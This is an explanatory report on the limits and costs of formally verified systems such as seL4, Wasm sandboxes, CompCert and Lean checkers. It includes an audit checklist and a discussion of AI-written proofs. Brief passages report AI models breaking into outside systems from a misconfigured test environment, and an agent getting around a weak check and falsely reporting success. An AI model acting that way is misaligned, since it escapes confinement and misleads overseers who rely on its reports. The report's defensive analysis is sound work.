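For example, a function might check that a position is below 100 before it reads an array. An attacker calls it many times with valid positions, so the processor starts predicting that the check will pass. Then the attacker passes a position far outside the array. Before the check fails, the processor reads a secret byte at that address and uses it to choose a second address to fetch. It discards both results, but the attacker can work out the byte by timing the cache to see which second address the processor fetched.

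Wasm sandboxes are especially exposed to speculative execution attacks because modules from different customers can share a process. The guard region helps with ordinary memory accesses because they need no bounds check that the processor could mispredict. Calls through a function table do need a check, and the processor also predicts where calls and returns will go. The proofs for VeriWasm and vWasm assume that the processor executes only the instructions on the program's actual path. A module can therefore meet the proven guarantees while a real processor briefly reads memory outside the sandbox.

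*Swivel* (2021), by several of the researchers behind RLBox, changes the compiler to prevent this. One version uses randomness to make attacks unlikely, and it slowed standard test programs by at most 10.3 per cent. Another rules them out if the processor behaves as its model assumes, and it slowed the programs by 3.3 to 240.2 per cent, depending on the program and the hardware. A host can also put customers who do not trust one another into separate processes, but then it loses the fast calls that made the sandbox attractive.

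Kernels need similar defences. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 9.0.0 Release* (2018) added protection on Intel-type processors against Spectre and against Meltdown, a related flaw that let programs read kernel memory. Builders can switch off the Meltdown protection for processors without the flaw, so an auditor should also check this setting, particularly if someone later replaces the processor.

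### Bugs in verified distributed systems

Assumptions have also failed in verified software other than kernels. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems in which several servers keep copies of the same data. All three had machine-checked proofs, but through testing and code review the researchers found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or made them give clients wrong answers.

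Eleven of the 16 bugs were in the thin layer of ordinary code that connects the proved part to the network, the disk and the operating system. Some of this code could not handle a message that was too large or a log file that a crash had cut short. Three bugs were in specifications, one of which failed to guarantee that each request takes effect exactly once. The other two were in the verification tools, and one of these could lead to a report of success after the prover had crashed. None of the bugs was in the proved protocols, the rules by which the servers agree.

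Fonseca and colleagues then wrote a toolkit that concentrates on these weak points, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. This is encouraging for an auditor, because the unproved layer may be small enough to test thoroughly, and the tester can use the assumptions to choose test cases, such as duplicated messages, short reads and a full disk.

Compilers allow a fairer comparison than the seL4 releases do. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) ran the same kind of random tests on many compilers. They found errors in the optimising stage of every compiler they tested except CompCert, whose optimising stage has a proof. They did find bugs in parts of CompCert that had no proof at the time. In a later review, *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022), Monniaux and Boulmé identify the formal models of the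 source and target languages, and the way the compiler calls unverified helper programs, as places where errors could still lead to wrong code.

### Can the proof checker be wrong?

A proof checker is a program, so it can have bugs. In August 2026, the developers of Lean, the language used for Cedar's proofs, published two accounts of soundness bugs in its checker, which could let it accept a false theorem. De Moura (2026) writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very effective at finding such bugs.

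The Lean project responded by adding four more checkers. One of them, con-leche, has a proof that it accepts only consistent sets of definitions, which rules out programming mistakes in its checking rules. Claude wrote the checker and the proof under close human supervision. The proof depends on Lean's official checker and on the consistency of set theory, and a bug in Lean's compiler could still introduce errors into the running program. The developers made a second version in Rust because the same bug is unlikely to exist in both compilers.

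Con-leche rechecks Lean's entire mathematics library in about 100 seconds on eight threads. seL4's proofs use a different system, Isabelle/HOL, which keeps the code that must be correct very small and allows a separate program to recheck a proof. The seL4 Foundation thinks its assumptions about the hardware and low-level code are much more likely to cause problems than the prover.

### Wrong beliefs about the deployment

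People can also be wrong about which system is running and what it is connected to. Until version 16.0.0, seL4's defaults for two Arm settings differed from the values used in the verification builds. A builder who kept the defaults could have shipped a kernel that the proof didn't cover while believing it was verified.

An upgrade can break an assumption in the builder's own code. On 32-bit processors, version 16.0.0 lets a block of free memory reach the end of the address space. For such a block, the 32-bit sum base + size overflows to 0, so a test of whether an address is below that sum fails for every address in the block. The NaCl sandbox had a similar overflow. The Foundation's notes recommend comparing with the last address in the block instead, which does not overflow.

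In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that AI models had broken into real outside systems during security tests, after a misconfiguration had connected their supposedly closed test environment to the internet. Any claim that a system is confined depends on its network connections, and the direct way to check them is to try to reach an outside system from inside the environment.

A keynote abstract for the seL4 Summit points out that a system can be unpredictable even when each component behaves exactly as proven. Someone has to be responsible for the conditions that don't belong to any single component.

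### An audit checklist

Where possible, the builder should turn an assumption into a check that runs with the system. Version 13.0.0 of seL4 added such a check after Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a possible problem in a function that was safe only for small values. The function now does nothing if it receives a larger value, and debugging builds also report it. This guards against a later kernel change that breaks the limit.

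Other assumptions need to be tested from outside. These tests can show that an assumption is false, but they can support it only for the cases tried. The builder should repeat the relevant tests after any change to the kernel, compiler, board or network.

| Assumption | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The running kernel is the verified one. | Compare the version, processor type and every build setting with the published list of verified configurations. Check that the installed image matches the one from that build. |
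| The kernel switches registers correctly. | List the registers in the processor manual. Give two guests different values for each, switch between them at many points, and look for a changed value. |
| Cache operations are harmless. | Call them on pages in every state, including pages whose page table is gone. Try the sequence behind each past flaw on every processor type in use. |
| The system starts in the intended state. | Read out the capabilities after start-up and compare them with the design. |
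| The processor matches its model. | Check the manufacturer's fault list for the exact model and revision, and confirm that each workaround is on. |
| Devices cannot write to protected memory. | Turn on the IOMMU, then program a device to write outside its area and confirm that the write fails. |
| Only one core runs the kernel. | Confirm that the other cores are off, or record that the proof does not cover the system. |
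| Secrets do not leak through timing. | Run a sender and a receiver in separate compartments and measure how many bits a second get through. |
| Speculation does not cross the sandbox. | Run known Spectre attacks against the deployed build, or keep secrets in a different process. |
| The unproved connecting code works. | Drop, repeat, shorten and enlarge messages. Make system calls fail, fill the disk, and cut the power during a write. |
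| The specification means what people intended. | Write down examples of forbidden behaviour and confirm that the specification excludes each one. |
| The proof is complete and the checker is right. | Search for steps that somebody assumed instead of proving, and recheck the proof with an independent checker. |
| The compartment has no other way out. | From inside it, try to reach the internet, other machines and every device, using the final cables and settings. |

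## Counting the size and cost of what was specified

Proving an enforcement kernel correct takes skilled people a long time, and so does auditing the proof's assumptions. Before choosing this approach, a builder needs to know how long the specification is, how much work the proof took, and which parts of that work must be repeated for every new system.

### The sizes side by side

*Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a blog post about misleading statistics in papers on verified operating systems, reports that seL4's abstract specification is 4,900 lines long. The table compares seL4 with two WebAssembly tools, the EverParse parsers in Microsoft's virtual switch, and the gate that Iammongkol and colleagues built to check requests against access rules. The vWasm figures come from a line count by Bosamiya and colleagues.

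| Component | Lines of specification | Lines of code | Lines of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, as first verified in 2009 | 4,900 | 8,500 | 165,000 by hand, 200,000 in all |
| vWasm, a sandboxing compiler | 2,068 for the processor model, plus a short theorem | 12,717, including proofs | Counted with the code |
| WaVe, a runtime for host functions | 43 for the three properties, 567 for the system calls | About 6,650, including proofs | Counted with the code |
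| Virtual-switch parsers | 5,026 | 22,393, generated | Generated |
| Access-rule gate | 245 | About 4,000, generated | Generated |

The seL4 proof took 11 person-years, and the team spent about nine more on tools and libraries that other proofs can reuse. Trustworthy Systems puts the whole project, including design and programming, at about 25 person-years. vWasm took two person-years. Its companion rWasm, which relies on the Rust compiler instead of a proof, took one person-month.

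Work on seL4 continued after 2009. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017) counted over 600,000 lines of proof, and Heiser puts the total in 2026 at well over a million. The kernel has grown only to between 10,000 and 12,000 lines. The newer proofs cover security theorems, more processor types and new features, including the mixed-criticality configuration, which Proofcraft's *News* (2026) describes as "years in the making".

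Researchers often compare projects by lines of proof per line of code, which comes to 19 for seL4. *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* calls this ratio meaningless and gives the example of a sorting function. One team might prove only that the output is in order. Another might also prove that every item in the output was in the input. A third might prove that the output is in order and that each item appears equally often in both. Only the third proof rules out turning 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1. All three teams can have the same code, but stronger properties need longer proofs.

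### Lines specified and lines confined

Heiser estimates that mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code, and seL4 can confine a whole copy of one. Even a system of ten million lines would have about 2,000 lines of confined code for each line of seL4's specification. This ratio makes the approach look better than it is, because it would double if the guest system doubled in size, even though nobody had proved anything more.

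The 4,900-line specification doesn't describe what the confined software is for. Klein and colleagues found that, across seL4's system calls, the specification grows in proportion to the code. At the same ratio, a specification for the 300,000-line invoice application would have about 173,000 lines. With a kernel, the company avoids writing those lines but has no definition of a correct payment.

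A more useful count covers everything in the trusted computing base for a given property, whether or not it has a proof. For safe flight on the HACMS helicopter, that includes seL4, the flight computer's 20,000 lines of C, and its unverified operating system.

### Why proof effort grows faster than the specification

Heiser's rule that proof effort grows with the square of the specification's length comes from *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification* (Matichuk, Murray and colleagues, 2015), which compared the length of each proof with the number of different definitions in the statement it proves. The study covered 15,018 lemmas, the smaller statements that make up a large proof, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Measurement and Estimation*.

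The blog post's intuitive explanation is that an engineer proving that code preserves some condition has to consider all the data that can affect the code and all the other code that can affect that data. If both grow in proportion to the system's size, the number of combinations grows with the square of that size.

Klein and colleagues report that proof length grows roughly with the square of specification size, but the pattern is much weaker when researchers count definitions that the proof never uses. A later study of about 200 collections of proofs found a good fit in only about 50, though software verification was well represented among them. Klein and colleagues also found that effort grows in proportion to proof length, which suggests that effort, too, grows roughly with the square of specification size. They did not consider this reliable enough to predict the effort a new project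 would take.

Suppose the square rule holds exactly, and compare one module that has a 4,000-line specification with four modules that do the same job:

| Arrangement | Calculation | Effort compared with one module |
|---|---|---|
| One module of 4,000 lines | 4,000² = 16,000,000 | 100% |
| Four modules of 1,000 lines | 4 × 1,000² = 4,000,000 | 25% |
| Four modules of 1,400 lines, because each must describe what it expects of the others | 4 × 1,400² = 7,840,000 | 49% |
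| The same four, plus a 1,500-line statement that they work together | 7,840,000 + 1,500² = 10,090,000 | 63% |
| Four modules of 2,000 lines | 4 × 2,000² = 16,000,000 | 100% |

Splitting a system into k equal modules saves nothing once each module's specification is √k times as long as its equal share. With four modules, the saving disappears when each specification doubles.

seL4 gains little from modules because almost everything in it depends on everything else. The blog post jokingly defines a microkernel as what remains after someone has pulled all the easy bits out of a kernel. Much of the verification effort went into conditions that every part of seL4 has to preserve.

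Splitting code into components works better outside the kernel, because seL4 isolates the components and an engineer can verify each one separately. Heiser describes LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4 from small components, most of them under 500 lines. Its driver for one Ethernet controller has 569 lines, compared with 4,775 for the Linux driver. Heiser reports that verifying such components with automated tools proved feasible in early trials.

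### Spreading the cost over many systems

The seL4 team deliberately made the kernel general so that one proof could serve many kinds of system. The proof and tools took 20 person-years, which few companies could justify for a single product. Spread over 100 products, that is about ten weeks of one person's work for each. Heiser thinks only a reusable component like this can justify the effort.

Amazon's cloud division has made a similar investment in a component that keeps customers' virtual machines apart. *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Becker, Chong and colleagues, 2026) reports about 330,000 lines of models and proofs, compared with 260,000 in an earlier announcement. The proofs do not yet cover every function. Each new proof benefits all the component's customers, because the same component runs on every server of that type.

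Other costs return with each system:

- *Dividing it.* Engineers have to find suitable boundaries and untangle code that crosses them. In HACMS, Boeing's own engineers did most of this work.
- *Writing the policy.* A proof about the kernel can't tell a company which suppliers to pay or how much to let an agent spend.
- *Checking the channels.* Each new interface needs its own format descriptions or validation functions, and somebody has to review them.
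- *Loss of speed.* Messages, copies and checks take time in every product, and engineers may have to redesign an interface that is too slow.

Expertise is also scarce. Heiser says that designing a good system on seL4 takes knowledge that people acquire slowly. Most successful deployments had close help from seL4's creators or came from companies that had hired several graduates of the creators' university. LionsOS and similar systems should make it easier to design a good system on seL4.

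If dividing a product, writing its policy and checking its channels takes three person-years, and 100 products share the kernel, the proof accounts for only about 6 per cent of the work on each product. Better tools for dividing software and describing interfaces would therefore save more work than an easier proof, which would hardly change the total.

Klein and colleagues concluded that verifying seL4 cost less than full high-assurance certification but about five times as much as good ordinary engineering. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* estimates that building secure systems on seL4 costs less than traditional testing. Both estimates come from people who helped build the kernel.

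### Proofs written by AI

AI has sharply reduced the human time that a large proof takes. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify xv6, a small Unix-like kernel whose designers had not planned for verification. xv6 has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, and the proof has about 1.6 million lines. The project took 102 days, including developing a new proof framework, and found 11 bugs in the kernel. Even if both researchers worked on it full-time, that is about seven person-months, compared with 11 person-years for seL4.

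The xv6 proof covers boot code, assembly code and several processor cores, which seL4's proofs leave out, but it does not cover noninterference, so one process might still leak data to another. The researchers did a good deal of the design themselves, and their instructions to the agents totaled about three times the length of their paper.

*SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) describes a small JavaScript engine with a just-in-time compiler, which generates machine code while a program runs. Attackers often exploit such compilers, and Microsoft linked about 45 per cent of the catalogued flaws in Chrome's engine since 2019 to just-in-time compilation. AI agents guided by one researcher wrote 6,500 lines of C and 485,000 lines of proof in four weeks. The proof shows that the finished program never crashes, whatever JavaScript it receives. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), one researcher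 directed agents for five weeks on a project that covered layers from application code down to a processor design.

The cost in money is less certain. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* that seL4's repository contains 70,000 to 140,000 proof goals. Proving them with AI at $12.60 each, the average for one existing agent, would cost about $0.9 million to $1.8 million. If a person-year costs $150,000, the original 11 person-years cost $1.65 million, and AI would save mostly time rather than money.

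Newer agents are cheaper. Xu and colleagues cut the cost by a factor of 2.3 to 4.7 compared with an agent from Amazon, by letting the model edit the structure of a proof instead of its text. The system in *Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification* (2026) cost between $0.48 and $1.20 per goal on average, including preparation. At those rates, 70,000 goals would cost $34,000 to $84,000. But a kernel's goals may be harder than the ones in that test, and the calculation assumes somebody has already worked out which 70,000 statements to prove.

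Agents do not yet succeed reliably on every system. *Vero* (2026) tested whether agents could complete whole verified repositories, either by writing only the proofs or by writing the code as well. In 116 of 172 combinations of agent and repository, the agent completed neither task. Agents that got stuck kept working on the proof when they could have rewritten the code to make it easier to prove. In *TLAPS-Bench* (November 2026), the best model proved 31 of 70 properties of real system designs.

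### Does cheap proof make the kernel unnecessary?

The case for verifying whole applications is stronger than it was in 2025. The xv6 project verified a file system, a shell and several user programs along with the kernel. Builders usually sandbox components like SafeJIT because they cannot trust them. If agents can prove within weeks that such a component is safe, a builder may not need a compartment and its channels.

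Proofs that are easy to produce help only when somebody can write down what to prove. The main xv6 theorem is about what appears on the console. If a user types "echo hello world", the system may print "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. Unlike the purpose of *echo*, the purpose of the invoice application doesn't fit in a sentence. Kaashoek and Zeldovich list as a limitation that the result depends on the theorem being meaningful.

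SafeJIT proves a short property, which avoids the difficulty of specifying a whole application. Its theorem would still hold if the engine computed wrong results, such as 5 for 2 + 2. Ebner points out that the theorem alone does not even rule out writing the wrong data to memory that the program is allowed to change, although intermediate steps of the proof establish stronger facts.

An incomplete specification can also hide serious mistakes. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and verified. One encoder passed its proof but worked for only one set of parameters, and a key-derivation routine passed with parts in the wrong order. Weaker checks, including known test cases, trials with other software and human review of the specification, have to catch such defects. In another case, an agent got around a weak check and reported success.

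Researchers enthusiastic about AI-written proofs largely agree about this limit. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), in which agents built verified checkers for solvers, concludes that "the specifications are where human attention now belongs". *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* likewise reserves human attention for statements, designs and rulings.

A proof about an application also covers only the verified version, whereas an isolation kernel's guarantee still holds after the application is updated. This matters most when nobody can know the code in advance, as with a browser plug-in or a script an AI agent writes as it works. Even the xv6 theorem covers a sandbox for unverified programs, which may print anything on the console until the next restart but can't make the kernel unsafe.

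AI-written proofs are therefore more likely to move a builder's boundary than to remove it. The HACMS cryptography component, which had no proof of correctness, would now be a good candidate for full verification, because encryption standards already define much of what it should do. A builder could also prove short safety properties of the larger components and keep the compartments as a second defence. A computer checks the proof, so its length matters less than that of the specification, which people have to read and agree on.

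### When returns diminish

The HACMS team warned that the approach is less worthwhile when a property depends on too many trusted components, or on very large ones. If every component can affect every other, four components have six pairs whose interactions must be examined, and twenty have 190. Proving each component correct separately is not enough, because two correct components can still fail together if messages arrive in an unexpected order.

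The same is true of an architecture that changes while the system runs. If users can install components and connect them in new ways, the engineers have to prove the property for every possible layout, or verify the program that creates the layouts. LionsOS avoids this by fixing its components and their connections in advance.

Separating two components also brings less benefit when they exchange large amounts of complicated data. Checking everything that passes between them may take more work than verifying one of them, and the checks may make the product too slow. It can be more practical to put both in one compartment and accept that a flaw in either affects the other.

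When a kernel serves only one product, one company bears its full cost. AI may now make a proof for a small custom kernel affordable to that company. But the company would still have to review the specification, test the assumptions about its hardware and repeat both after changes, whereas seL4's users share much of that work.
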